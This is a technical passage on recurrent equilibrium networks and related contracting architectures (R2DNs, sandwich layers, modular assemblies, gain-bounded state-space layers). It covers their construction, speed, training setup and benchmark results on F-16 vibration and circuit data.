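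| Model | Setting |
|---|---|
| Stable linear system | $B_1 = 0$, $D_{21} = 0$ |
| Contracting recurrent network of the 2020 convex model | $D_{11} = 0$ |
| Deep feedforward network | No state, $D_{11}$ filled layer by layer |
| Wiener model (linear system followed by a static nonlinearity) | $B_1 = 0$, $C_2 = 0$ |
| Hammerstein model (static nonlinearity followed by a linear system) | $B_2 = 0$, $C_1 = 0$ |
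| Nonlinear function of a finite window of inputs | $A$ and $B_2$ form a shift register, $B_1 = 0$ |

The 2020 model includes the implicit networks with a diagonal metric and the networks with norm-constrained weights. Revay and colleagues therefore say that a REN can represent all *previously known* sets of contracting recurrent networks. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) repeats the claim without "previously known", which makes it too strong. Every REN contracts in a fixed metric, so the set excludes networks that contract only in a varying metric.

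Such a network may still be close to a REN. Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021) proved a universality theorem in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*. For any contracting and Lipschitz system, any limit on the size of the inputs and any tolerance, the outputs of a sufficiently large REN stay within that tolerance of the system's outputs at all times. The theorem requires a non-polynomial activation, such as ReLU or tanh.

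The proof first shows that such a system has fading memory. Boyd and Chua's theorem then implies that a function of finitely many past inputs can approximate it, and a REN can represent that function with a shift register and a static network. The REN in the proof therefore has no nonlinear feedback through its state, which must hold the whole window of inputs. As with the earlier universality theorems, it remains open how large the network must be and whether training will succeed.

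The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the approximating REN has the same Lipschitz bound as the target. Two functions can differ by less than 0.01 everywhere even if one has small, steep ripples that give it a much larger Lipschitz constant. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that RENs with a prescribed bound $\gamma$ can approximate every system with that bound.

The flight-control paper also states the universality result without the limit on the inputs. The limit matters in practice, because a REN that matches a system for inputs between $-1$ and 1 may differ from it greatly at 5. The REN will still be contracting there, since the certificate covers all inputs.

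An engineer has to choose $n$ and $q$ before training. If the state turns out to be larger than necessary, *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) gives methods to shrink it without losing either guarantee.

### Compared with constrained training

The older methods optimize the weights directly and handle the inequality separately. One simple approach adds a penalty term to the loss whenever the weights violate the inequality. Training can still produce weights that violate it if they fit the data better, so the engineer has to check the finished model.

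When a linear matrix inequality (LMI) constrains the weights, projecting them back into the admissible set requires solving a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over positive-definite matrices. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method for training controllers that solves such a program at every step and searches only a convex approximation of the intended set.

Interior-point methods, which use the barrier penalty described earlier, need the barrier's gradient, a line search that keeps every step inside the set, and an outer loop that gradually weakens the barrier. According to the 2020 paper on equilibrium networks, barriers and projections become a major bottleneck even for moderately sized networks of up to about 100 neurons.

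A direct parameterization replaces all this with a few matrix products and the inverse of $E$. A program computes these once per parameter update, not at every time step of the simulation. In the MNIST experiment, an epoch took 14.8 seconds for the equilibrium network with a Lipschitz bound of 5 and 16.1 seconds for the unconstrained one. Patricia Pauli and colleagues had trained Lipschitz-bounded feedforward networks with a constrained method, which took almost 50 times as long as training without the constraint. Their network had an error of 3.55% and a certified bound of 8.74, while the bounded equilibrium network had an error of 1.81% and a bound of 5, though the two also differ in architecture.

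*BoBDeLaN* (2026), a robot control paper that uses a REN, notes that the certificate holds whether or not the optimizer converges. Unconstrained equilibrium networks are not even guaranteed to have an output, and Revay and colleagues saw some become unstable during training.

Writing a positive-definite matrix as $X^\top X$ is an established technique for large semidefinite programs, known as the Burer–Monteiro method. The problem is then no longer convex in the free variables, but this makes little difference when the loss is already nonconvex, as it is when a recurrent network is trained on its simulated outputs. If the loss is convex in $E$, $F$ and the other implicit matrices, and the model is small, an LMI solver can find the global optimum, which gradient descent on $X$ may miss.

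The LMI also makes it easier to impose structure on $D_{11}$. To obtain separate layers, an engineer can require certain entries of $\tilde D$ to be zero, and the constraint remains convex. In the direct parameterization, those zeros would require zeros in the middle block of $X^\top X$, so the entries of $X$ would no longer be free. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) gives this difficulty and the computation needed to solve the equilibrium layer at every time step as reasons for replacing the layer with an ordinary feedforward network.

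## Building larger and faster models with the same guarantee

At every time step, a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has to solve an equation for the outputs of all its neurons, and the computation this takes grows quickly with the size of the network. The number of trainable parameters also grows with the square of the number of neurons and states. Several other constructions reduce the computation and the number of parameters while keeping contraction, a gain bound or both, each with a different tradeoff.

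### Where a REN loses time

Even in an acyclic REN, the program has to compute the neurons one after another. A GPU is fast because it can do thousands of operations at once, so a long chain of tiny operations leaves most of it idle. Training adds a second chain of the same length, because the program finds the gradient by solving the same kind of equation from the last neuron back to the first.

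Timings by Barbara and colleagues show that the chain makes the time per pixel roughly proportional to the number of neurons. A REN with 152 neurons took 225 ms to read a 784-pixel image on their GPU, or 287 µs per pixel. One with 78 neurons took 157 ms for 1,024 pixels, or 153 µs per pixel. Both come to just under 2 µs per neuron per pixel.

The parameter count depends mainly on the free matrix $X$, which has $(2n+q)^2$ entries for $n$ states and $q$ neurons. In the larger of those two networks, with 96 states, $X$ has 118,336 of the roughly 130,000 trainable parameters. Doubling both the states and the neurons would quadruple the number of entries in $X$.

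### Replacing the equilibrium layer

The robust recurrent deep network (R2DN) removes the matrix $D_{11}$, through which neurons feed each other within a time step. In place of the single activation $s$ it puts a whole feedforward network $\phi$:

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B_1w(t) + B_2u(t) + b_x, \qquad v(t) = C_1x(t) + D_{12}u(t) + b_v, \qquad w(t) = \phi(v(t)).$$

The network $\phi$ can have many layers, but its Lipschitz bound must be 1. For two copies of the R2DN with the same inputs, this means $|\Delta w| \le |\Delta v|$. The linear part has to satisfy a matching condition. If $V$ is the squared distance between the two states in some metric, then

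$$V(t+1) - V(t) < |\Delta w(t)|^2 - |\Delta v(t)|^2$$

whenever $\Delta x$ and $\Delta w$ are not both zero. The right side is never positive, so the distance shrinks at every step. Control engineers call this a small-gain argument, because the gain around the loop through the linear part and $\phi$ is below 1.

The weights come from free numbers in much the same way as in a REN. Choose any $X$ of size $2n \times 2n$, any $Y$ of size $n \times n$, and any $C_1$ and $\tilde B_1$. Then form

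$$H = X^\top X + \varepsilon I + \begin{bmatrix} C_1^\top C_1 & 0 \\ 0 & \tilde B_1\tilde B_1^\top \end{bmatrix}, \qquad E = \tfrac12(H_{11} + H_{22} + Y - Y^\top),$$

and set $A = E^{-1}H_{21}$ and $B_1 = E^{-1}\tilde B_1$. All other weights of the linear part are free. With one state, suppose that $X^\top X + \varepsilon I$ has diagonal entries 2 and 1 and off-diagonal entry 0.8, and let $C_1 = 0.5$, $\tilde B_1 = 0.4$ and $Y = 0$. Then $E = 1.705$, $A = 0.469$ and $B_1 = 0.235$. The slope of $\phi$ can be anywhere between $-1$ and 1, so the slope of the state update lies between 0.35 and 0.59.

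Rewriting a model can make it satisfy a small-gain condition that it fails in its original form. This matters because the small-gain condition looks stricter than the REN's, which also exploits the fact that activations never decrease. For example, the update $x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) - 0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x(t))$ contracts, because its slope is either 0.1 or 0.9. In this form, its linear part has a gain of $0.8/(1-0.9) = 8$ and fails the condition. If the same update is written as $0.5x(t) - 0.4|x(t)|$, the linear part has a gain of 0.8 and the nonlinear part, $-|x|$, has a Lipschitz bound of 1, so the condition holds. Barbara and colleagues make a similar point about rescaling the signals between the two parts. Since training adjusts both parts together, it can find a split between them that satisfies the condition.

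To prescribe a Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ for the whole R2DN, the engineer currently has to set $D_{22}$, the direct linear path from input to output, to zero. The output can still respond immediately through $\phi$, but Barbara and colleagues warn that removing the linear path may make the model less expressive when the bound is tight. They have not yet extended the construction to the other constraints that a REN can satisfy, such as passivity.

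Dividing $k$ neurons among $L$ layers requires about $k^2/L$ weights, compared with about $k^2$ in an equilibrium layer. For 1,000 neurons in ten layers, that is roughly 100,000 weights instead of a million. The designer can also choose a convolutional network for $\phi$, or a transformer-like network with a suitable Lipschitz bound. Convolutional structure is hard to impose on a REN's equilibrium layer.

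### How R2DNs compare with RENs

The 2026 version of the R2DN paper compares the two architectures on five tasks, using models with similar numbers of parameters. In the second task, an observer estimates the full state of a system from partial measurements.

| Task | REN inference | R2DN inference | Speedup | R2DN's result compared with REN's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling F-16 vibrations | 283 µs per step | 12.6 µs | 22.4× | Slightly worse |
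| Observer for a reaction–diffusion process | 375 µs per step | 12.5 µs | 30.0× | Better |
| Feedback control | 767 µs per step | 16.8 µs | 45.7× | Similar |
| Permuted sequential MNIST | 225 ms per image | 8.25 ms | 27.3× | Similar |
| Sequential CIFAR-10 | 157 ms per image | 10.8 ms | 14.5× | Slightly worse |

Training was faster too, most clearly on tasks that require simulating long sequences in every epoch. Barbara and colleagues claim a smaller speedup, up to about tenfold, for training and inference together.

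They also fitted increasingly large RENs and R2DNs to a single nonlinear function with a slope of at most about 0.9. As the fit improved, computation time rose much more steeply for the RENs than for the R2DNs. The R2DNs needed little extra time because they used ten layers throughout and grew only in width, which a GPU handles in parallel.

All these models were contracting but had no prescribed Lipschitz bound, so the results do not show how an R2DN performs under a tight $\gamma$, where the missing $D_{22}$ could matter. The speedups also depend on the hardware. Solving an acyclic REN neuron by neuron is much less of a disadvantage on a CPU, so an engineer deploying a small controller there is unlikely to see a 45-fold speedup.

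### Layers with a Lipschitz bound of 1

The simplest way to build $\phi$ is to divide every weight matrix by its largest singular value. Each layer then has a Lipschitz bound of 1, and so does the network. But this excludes many networks that meet the bound as a whole. For example, $-|x| = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is a two-neuron network with Lipschitz constant 1, but its two weight matrices each have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of their norms is 2.

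Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, avoid this loss with a sandwich layer, which places the activation between two linked matrices:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\, s(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bh_{\text{in}} + b), \qquad AA^\top + BB^\top = I.$$

Here $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and $A$ and $B$ belong to this layer alone. They come from free matrices $X$ and $Y$ through the Cayley transform,

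$$Z = X - X^\top + Y^\top Y, \qquad A^\top = (I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z), \qquad B^\top = -2Y(I+Z)^{-1}.$$

With one neuron and $Y = 0.5$, this gives $A = 0.6$ and $B = -0.8$, whose squares sum to 1. The layer's steepest slope is then $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.96$.

The slope constraint from the contraction condition also proves the bound here. Let $\Delta w$ be the difference between the activations' outputs for two inputs, and let $z = B^\top\Psi\Delta w$. With $\Psi^2$ as the multipliers, the constraint says that $|\Psi\Delta w|^2 \le \sqrt2\, z^\top\Delta h_{\text{in}}$. Since $AA^\top = I - BB^\top$,

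$$|\Delta h_{\text{out}}|^2 = 2|\Psi\Delta w|^2 - 2|z|^2 \le 2\sqrt2\,z^\top\Delta h_{\text{in}} - 2|z|^2 = |\Delta h_{\text{in}}|^2 - |\Delta h_{\text{in}} - \sqrt2 z|^2,$$

which is at most $|\Delta h_{\text{in}}|^2$.

Wang and Manchester prove that stacks of these layers, with a scaling factor at each end, represent exactly the feedforward networks that satisfy the tightest Lipschitz test computable in polynomial time. They also fitted a square wave, which a model fits best by being as steep as it can. With a prescribed bound of 10, the sandwich network reached 94.0% of the bound, compared with 67.9% for the best of three other constructions. In a sandwich network with a bound of 1, the product of the layers' norms was 65.9, so multiplying norms would have overestimated its sensitivity by a factor of about 66.

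On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a sandwich network with 12 million parameters classified 56.5% of test images correctly, and 47.1% under small attacks. A network of residual layers with 118 million parameters scored 54.8% and 44.0%. Training took 23 seconds per epoch for the sandwich network and 121 for the residual one. But when Wang and Manchester counted only images whose classification they could prove safe from such attacks, a rival network with 236 million parameters did slightly better than a sandwich network with 26 million, at 36.5% against 35.3%.

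The main extra computation in a sandwich layer is the matrix inverse in the Cayley transform, which only has to be computed once for a fixed set of weights, however long the sequence.

### Models with many states

An R2DN with $n$ states still needs a free matrix $X$ with $4n^2$ entries, or four million for 1,000 states. Barbara and colleagues suggest replacing $X^\top X$ with $\bar X^\top\bar X$ plus a nonnegative diagonal matrix, where $\bar X$ has only a few rows. With 20 rows, the number of parameters falls from four million to 42,000. This saves parameters but not running time, because the recurrence is still dense. They also suggest splitting the linear part into many small systems that run in parallel. They leave a detailed study of both ideas to future work.

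An engineer can also train a large model and shrink its state afterwards. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* uses the metric $P$ that comes with every trained REN. Choose a matrix $V$ with $n$ rows and as many independent columns as the smaller model should have states. At each step, the reduced model turns its short state $\hat x$ into a full state $V\hat x$, applies the original update and projects the result back with

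$$W^\top = (V^\top PV)^{-1}V^\top P.$$

This projection finds the nearest state of the form $V\hat x$, with distance measured in $P$. It never increases the distance between two states, so the reduced model contracts at the same guaranteed rate and keeps any Lipschitz bound that the metric certifies. A program can multiply the matrices beforehand, so the reduced model never has to compute the full state.

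The guarantee holds for every such $V$, even one that reduces the model to a single useless state, so the choice of $V$ affects only accuracy. The paper chooses $V$ with an iterative algorithm designed to match the linear part of the original model. On a randomly generated REN with 100 states, 100 neurons and a Lipschitz bound of 2, reducing the state to 10 dimensions left errors more than ten times smaller than the output. This example does not show how well the method works on a trained model, and no theorem bounds the output error. The reduced REN also keeps all 100 neurons, so solving the equilibrium layer still takes many sequential steps. The method also applies to R2DNs, which do not have this bottleneck.

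### Assemblies of small stable networks

Another way to build a large model is to connect small contracting ones. Arbitrary connections can destroy stability, so *RNNs of RNNs* gives a rule for safe ones. Its networks run in continuous time:

$$\tau\dot x_i = -x_i + W_i s(x_i) + \sum_j L_{ij}x_j + u_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the state of module $i$, the number $\tau$ sets the speed, and $L_{ij}$ carries signals from module $j$ to module $i$. If each module on its own contracts in a metric $M_i$, the whole assembly contracts when

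$$L_{ij} = B_{ij} - M_i^{-1}B_{ji}^\top M_j$$

for any matrices $B_{ij}$, which an optimizer can train freely. The rule makes every connection part of a negative feedback loop. For example, take two modules with one state each and metrics 1 and 4. If $B_{12} = 3$ and $B_{21} = 0$, then $L_{12} = 3$ and $L_{21} = -0.75$. Weighted by the metrics, the two connections have strengths of 3 and $-3$. Their effects on the total squared distance cancel, so the modules' own contraction decides the outcome.

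One-way connections also preserve contraction, even when they are nonlinear, so the combined system can serve as a module in a larger one.

The cancellation is exact only in continuous time. Consider two modules with $\dot x = -x$, joined by connections of strength 10 and $-10$. The continuous system contracts, but an Euler simulation with a step size of 0.1 multiplies the difference between two trajectories by about 1.35 at each step. The simulation contracts only if the step size is below 0.02.

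The best results came from modules with fixed random weights, of which only 3.3% were nonzero. Training changed only the input and output layers and the connections between modules. An assembly of 16 modules, each with 32 neurons, had 130,000 trainable parameters and averaged 64.7% accuracy on sequential CIFAR-10 over ten runs and 96.9% on permuted sequential MNIST over four. The highest published sequential CIFAR-10 result in the paper's comparison was 91.1%, from S4, a state-space model with 7.9 million parameters. The gap reflects differences in size and architecture as well as the stability constraint.

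In a control experiment, removing the constraint from the connections of a 24-module assembly lowered its accuracy on permuted MNIST from 96.7% to 47.0%. The constraint therefore helped an architecture designed around it. The result does not generalize to all recurrent networks, because the modules here were fixed and random, so training could not adjust them to compensate for destabilizing connections.

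### State-space layers with a prescribed gain

S4 belongs to a family of models whose recurrence is linear in the state. Nonlinear functions act only between layers, separately at each time step. This makes long sequences much faster to process, because two successive linear steps combine into one:

$$A_2(A_1x + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2A_1)x + (A_2b_1 + b_2).$$

A parallel scan combines the steps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. The number of rounds is proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so 1,000 steps take about ten rounds if the hardware has enough parallel capacity.

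*L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) gives such a model a prescribed gain. If layer $i$ has a linear part with gain $\gamma_i$, a nonlinear part with Lipschitz bound $\zeta_i$, and a skip connection, its total gain is at most $\gamma_i\zeta_i + 1$. The product of these bounds over all layers limits the gain of the stack, and the model scales its final matrix to meet the prescribed total. *L2RU* defines gain by comparing the size of one output with the size of its input. Because the recurrent parts are linear and the rest is Lipschitz, the same product also limits the difference between two outputs relative to the difference between their inputs.

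The bound can be loose. With six layers and $\gamma_i\zeta_i = 1$ in each, the product is 64, and the model reaches that gain only if the worst cases of all the layers coincide.

Massai and colleagues offer two versions of the linear part. The first has a dense state matrix and can represent almost every linear system that meets the bound, if the input, state and output have the same dimension. But a dense matrix prevents efficient use of the parallel scan. The second has a complex diagonal state matrix and works well with the scan, but it derives the metric from that matrix instead of leaving it free, so it cannot represent some systems that meet the bound.

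They tested the two versions on a linear system with eight states and a gain of 3. The dense version had a much lower error for every prescribed bound from 1 to 12. It recovered the true gain once the bound was moderately above 3, but fell slightly short of it at a bound of exactly 3 because its formulas become numerically sensitive near the limit. The diagonal version's gain stayed well below 3 even with the loosest bounds. This comparison covers only the linear parts, and in a full model the nonlinear functions may make up for some of the diagonal version's weakness.

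*Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) chooses the diagonal version for controllers. This version needs less computation, and the paper notes that it also lets a designer initialize the eigenvalues with magnitudes as close to 1 as desired, which helps the model learn to retain information for a long time.

### Evaluating a nonlinear recurrence in parallel

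A parallel scan does not work directly on a nonlinear recurrence, but a program can use it repeatedly. It starts with a guess for the whole state sequence, replaces the update at every time step by its linear approximation around the guess, and solves the resulting linear recurrence with a scan:

$$x^{\text{new}}(t) = f_t(x^{\text{old}}(t-1)) + J_t\left(x^{\text{new}}(t-1) - x^{\text{old}}(t-1)\right).$$

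Here $f_t$ is the update with the input at time $t$ filled in, and $J_t$ is its Jacobian at the old guess. The result becomes the next guess. After $T$ rounds the sequence is exact, because each round makes at least one more time step correct. But running all $T$ rounds is slower than ordinary step-by-step evaluation, so the method is useful only if a few rounds are enough.

Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, show that this depends on how the network treats small errors. They measure it by the largest Lyapunov exponent,

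$$\lambda = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\log\|J_TJ_{T-1}\cdots J_1\|,$$

which is the average rate at which a tiny difference grows. In a contracting network, $\lambda$ is at most $\ln\alpha$ and therefore negative. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a guide to these methods, uses the same exponent and gives contractive maps as examples of suitable systems.

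Contraction helps because a guess that nearly satisfies the recurrence must be close to the true sequence. The total error is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the total violation of the recurrence, both measured in the metric, whatever the sequence length. This follows from the same argument that limited the gain from input to state. In a recurrence that multiplies differences by 1.1 at each step, the error from a violation at the first step grows about $10^{41}$-fold over 1,000 steps, so a guess can nearly satisfy the recurrence and still be far from the true sequence.

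For sufficiently contracting networks, Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the total time grows only as $(\log T)^2$, given enough parallel processors. One logarithm comes from the scan and the other from the number of rounds. The proof assumes that a certain constant does not grow with $T$. In general that constant can grow exponentially, so a negative exponent alone does not ensure the fast rate.

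The method needed between 697 and 30,000 rounds on nine chaotic systems simulated for 30,000 steps, but only 2 to 14 on stable observers for the same systems. It was also timed on random networks with 100 neurons and 1,000 time steps, where it ran about ten times faster than step-by-step evaluation when the exponent was negative and 10 to 100 times slower when the network was chaotic. The timing test processed one sequence at a time, which leaves a GPU mostly idle during step-by-step evaluation, so large batches would probably reduce the speedup.

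Memory is the main obstacle. The method stores a Jacobian for every time step, so a network with 1,000 states run for 1,000 steps requires storing a billion numbers, or 4 GB in single precision. Keeping only the diagonals of the Jacobians saves most of this memory but requires more rounds.

Contraction everywhere is not necessary. Gonzalez and colleagues also simulated a particle moving at random between two wells, where nearby paths converge inside each well and separate between them. Because the particle spent most of its time in the wells, $\lambda$ was negative, and about 35 rounds were enough for 10,000 steps. A contracting parameterization, however, keeps $\lambda$ negative throughout training. Gonzalez and colleagues point to a 7-billion-parameter nonlinear language model trained with this method, which uses weight clipping to keep convergence fast.

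### Choosing a construction

| Situation | Choice | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on a CPU, or a need for passivity | Acyclic REN | Computes neurons one by one |
| Long training sequences on a GPU, or image and audio inputs | R2DN | Slightly less accurate on some tasks; no direct linear path from input to output if $\gamma$ is prescribed |
| Feedforward network with a tight Lipschitz bound | Sandwich layers | A matrix inverse per layer at every parameter update |
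| Existing contracting modules to combine | Negative-feedback assembly | Feedback connections must be linear, and discrete simulation needs small steps |
| Very long sequences with a prescribed gain | State-space layers, diagonal version | May use much less than the permitted gain |
| Moderate sequences with a tight gain limit | State-space layers, dense version | Runs step by step |
| Trained REN or R2DN with too many states for its device | State reduction | No limit on the added error; same number of neurons |
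| Nonlinear contracting model that is slow on long sequences | Repeated parallel scans | Large memory use; weaker convergence guarantee as $\alpha$ approaches 1 |

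## Training the model and measuring what the constraint costs

An engineer can train a directly parameterized network with an ordinary training loop. Instability never makes the loss explode, but the constraint can still keep the error high without any obvious warning. The engineer therefore has to choose the starting point and training sequences carefully, then measure how much the constraint raises the error.

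### Setting up the run

In a contracting network, the gradient with respect to an old input shrinks at least as fast as that input's influence. With a contraction rate of 0.9 and an overshoot of 1, at most 0.003% of the influence remains after 100 steps, while with a rate of 0.99 up to 37% can remain. A network that starts with a small rate therefore gives the optimizer almost no information about slow behaviour. If disturbances in the real system decay with time constant $\tau$ and samples arrive every $\Delta$ seconds, a sensible starting rate is $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$. For a room with a time constant of 30 minutes and one sample per minute, this is 0.967.

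A random free matrix $X$ usually gives a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) a short memory. If the entries of $X$ are drawn independently from one normal distribution and $Y_1 = 0$, random-matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues of $A$ should lie within roughly $\sqrt{n/(2n+q)}$ of zero. With 75 states and 150 neurons, this radius is 0.5, so the effect of an earlier state through the linear part almost disappears within seven steps. Multiplying $X$ by a constant hardly changes this, because the scale cancels when the procedure computes $A$.

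*Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* starts near the edge of stability instead. It draws random weights whose eigenvalues fill a disc of radius 1.2, then solves a convex problem to find a nearby contracting network. For a REN, the engineer can choose the starting weights and work backwards. With $E = M = \Lambda = I$ and no connections into the neurons from the state or from each other, the matrix from the construction is

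$$H = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 & A^\top \\ 0 & 2I & G^\top \\ A & G & I \end{bmatrix},$$

and a Cholesky factorization of $H - \varepsilon I$ gives the starting $X$. A diagonal $A$ with entries from 0.9 to 0.99 provides a range of memory lengths. The weights $G$ from the neurons into the slow states have to start small, or $H$ is not positive definite. With a single state and $A = 0.99$, their squares must sum to less than 0.04.

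Training segments must be longer than the memory the task needs. If an input matters for 300 steps, a 100-step segment is too short to capture its full effect. The unknown starting state also affects the early outputs of each segment. At a contraction rate of 0.99 and an overshoot of 1, its influence takes 458 steps to fall to 1%, which is most of a 512-step segment. The engineer can leave the first steps out of the loss, carry the state over from the preceding segment, or train the starting state along with the weights.

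To measure how much the constraint reduces performance, the engineer also trains an unconstrained network of the same size on the same data, with the same tuning effort. The engineer then trains a contracting network without a prescribed Lipschitz bound, followed by a series of networks with smaller and smaller $\gamma$.

The value of $\gamma$ depends on the units. If the engineer divides the inputs by their standard deviation, 50 newtons, and the outputs by theirs, 0.2 m/s², a bound of 10 for the scaled data means $10 \times 0.2/50 = 0.04$ m/s² per newton in the original units.

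### Estimating sensitivity from below

The prescribed $\gamma$ is an upper limit, and a trained network may be much less sensitive. Revay and colleagues estimate the actual sensitivity by searching for the pair of input sequences $u$ and $v$ that maximizes

$$\frac{\|y_u - y_v\|}{\|u - v\|},$$

where $y_u$ and $y_v$ are the outputs from the same starting state and the norms cover the whole sequence. The search works as follows:

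1. Take a recorded input $u$ and add a small random sequence to obtain $v$.
2. Run the network on both and compute the ratio.
3. Compute the gradient of the ratio with respect to $u$, $v$ and the starting state, and take a step that increases it.
4. Repeat until the ratio stops growing, then start again from other inputs and keep the largest value.

Every pair of inputs gives a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, but gradient ascent may miss the worst pair. If the search finds 8.8 in a network with a guaranteed bound of 10, the true value lies between 8.8 and 10. An ordinary LSTM has no guaranteed upper bound, so a low result may only mean that the search missed the worst pair.

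The search also needs long sequences. For example, the recurrence $x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) + u(t)$ has a gain of 100, but a constant input offset produces a ratio of only about 24 over 50 steps and about 92 over 1,000 steps.

### The F-16 and Wiener–Hammerstein benchmarks

Revay and colleagues applied this procedure in 2021 to recorded vibrations of an F-16 fighter jet. A shaker on the wing excited the structure, and three accelerometers measured its response. The data consist of seven experiments at different amplitudes, with 73,728 samples each. The researchers trained the networks on four experiments and used them to predict the other three.

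Training lasted 70 epochs on sequences of 1,024 steps. The learning rate started at 0.001 and fell tenfold every 20 epochs. The plain recurrent network had 340 neurons, the LSTM had 170, and the RENs had 75 states and 150 neurons. Revay and colleagues report about 118,000 parameters for every model. That figure is right for the full REN, but the acyclic REN doesn't use the free matrix $Y_2$, so by their formulas it has only about 97,000.

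The error in the table is the norm of the prediction error divided by the norm of the measured output.

| Prescribed $\gamma$ | Acyclic REN: sensitivity found | Share of the bound | Acyclic REN: error | Full REN: sensitivity found | Full REN: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 88% | 30.0% | 9.1 | 30.3% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 88% | 25.7% | 17.1 | 26.8% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 92% | 20.1% | 36.0 | 21.8% |
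| 60 | 44.9 | 75% | 18.5% | 44.6 | 19.9% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 61% | 17.2% | 57.9 | 19.3% |
| None | 91.0 | – | 16.2% | 85.3 | 16.8% |

The first reductions in sensitivity raise the error less than later ones do. Imposing a bound of $\gamma = 40$ cuts the acyclic network's measured sensitivity by 60% and raises its error by 3.9 percentage points. Tightening the bound to $\gamma = 10$ cuts the remaining sensitivity by 76% but adds another 9.9 points of error. The full REN is no better than the acyclic one at any bound, so the equilibrium solver brought no benefit on this task. The table doesn't report the spread across repeated training runs, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

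The ordinary networks were far more sensitive than the RENs. Revay and colleagues list gains of 980, 290, 37 and 8.6 for four models, for input changes with a norm of at most 0.05. Their discussion implies that these belong, in order, to the plain recurrent network, the LSTM, and RENs with bounds of 40 and 10, which fits their statement that a REN typically had about 10% of the plain network's sensitivity. An input change of 0.05 could therefore change the plain network's output by 49, compared with 0.43 for the most tightly bounded REN. The RENs with large or no prescribed bounds also had slightly lower errors than the LSTM.

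The second benchmark was a Wiener–Hammerstein electronic circuit, in which a static nonlinearity sits between two linear filters. Strong noise inside the circuit disturbed the training data but not the test data. The models had about 42,000 parameters and trained for 60 epochs on sequences of 512 steps. The REN's sensitivity was typically about 1% of the plain network's, and the REN again had the best trade-off between error and sensitivity.

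These early results come from the group that invented the REN. Barbara and colleagues, who later compared it with the R2DN on the F-16 data, belong to the same group. Both benchmarks also suit the method, because the vibrations die away and the effect of old inputs fades in the circuit, which has stable filters.

### When the constraint is the problem

In the F-16 results, the limit clearly constrains the model at 40 and below, where the measured sensitivity stays near the limit and the error rises each time the limit falls. A high error alone can have many causes, which the baseline and the sensitivity search help to separate.

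| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity stays close to $\gamma$, and the error rises as $\gamma$ falls | The bound excludes better models | Raise $\gamma$ if the application allows it |
| Sensitivity is far below $\gamma$, but the error is well above the baseline's | A strict certificate, poor optimization or too little memory | Remove the prescribed $\gamma$, then restart with slower states |
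| The network learns fast changes but not slow ones | The initial rate is too small, or the segments are too short | Start nearer 1 and lengthen the segments |
| The error grows with the time since the last relevant event | The network forgets too soon | Check the memory horizon and consider external memory |
| The unconstrained baseline is equally inaccurate | Poor data or a model that is too small | Fix these before blaming the constraint |
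| The training error is low, but the test error is high | Overfitting | Lower $\gamma$ or collect more varied data |

### Three sources of extra error

Some of the extra error comes from the contraction or Lipschitz constraint itself. Because of the memory limit described earlier, no contracting network can latch a value forever. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 10 also cannot reproduce $y = 50u$. Its relative error over inputs of equal size and opposite sign is at least 80%, however well it is trained.

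The sweep over $\gamma$ comes closest to isolating the error added by the gain bound, because only the permitted gain changes while the architecture and data stay the same. At bounds of 40 and below, the F-16 models reached roughly nine tenths of the permitted gain. This suggests, but does not prove, that most of the added error came from the limit on sensitivity and would remain under a more accurate certificate. A network can reach the limit for one pair of inputs and still be too constrained for others. The sweep cannot show how much error contraction itself adds, because the networks without a prescribed bound were also contracting.

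The constraint is also stricter than necessary, because the matrix inequality is a sufficient condition and rejects some networks that have the property. The F-16 results may show this effect. The network trained with $\gamma = 100$ was less sensitive and less accurate than the one with no prescribed bound, although the search found a sensitivity of only 61. The certificate may overestimate this network's sensitivity, so that the constraint binds well before the true gain reaches 100. But the search may also have missed the worst inputs, and the difference in error is only one point.

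Comparing two contracting model classes gives stronger evidence. On the same benchmark, Revay and colleagues report an error of 16% for the acyclic REN and 24% for their 2020 model. Neither had a prescribed Lipschitz bound, so both had the same guarantee, but the REN class admits more models. The difference in error does not isolate the effect of the 2020 model's stricter condition, because the REN can also have several layers within a time step and the older model trains with a barrier penalty.

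The constraint may also make good weights harder to find. *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* tests this with five versions of a network on a simulated system near the edge of stability:

| Version | Structure | Initialization | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Implicit | Near the edge of stability | Contraction |
| B | Implicit | Near the edge of stability | None |
| C | Implicit | Small random weights | None |
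| D | Ordinary | Random | None |
| E | Ordinary | Random, then projected | Every spectral norm at most 1 |

A and B differ only in the contraction constraint, and A trained as well as B. Both trained much faster than C, so the initialization mattered more than the constraint did. E trained far worse than D, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of harder optimization from that of a narrower set of functions. On the F-16 data, the REN needed about as many epochs as the LSTM and reached a slightly lower training loss, so the constraint didn't visibly make optimization harder there either.

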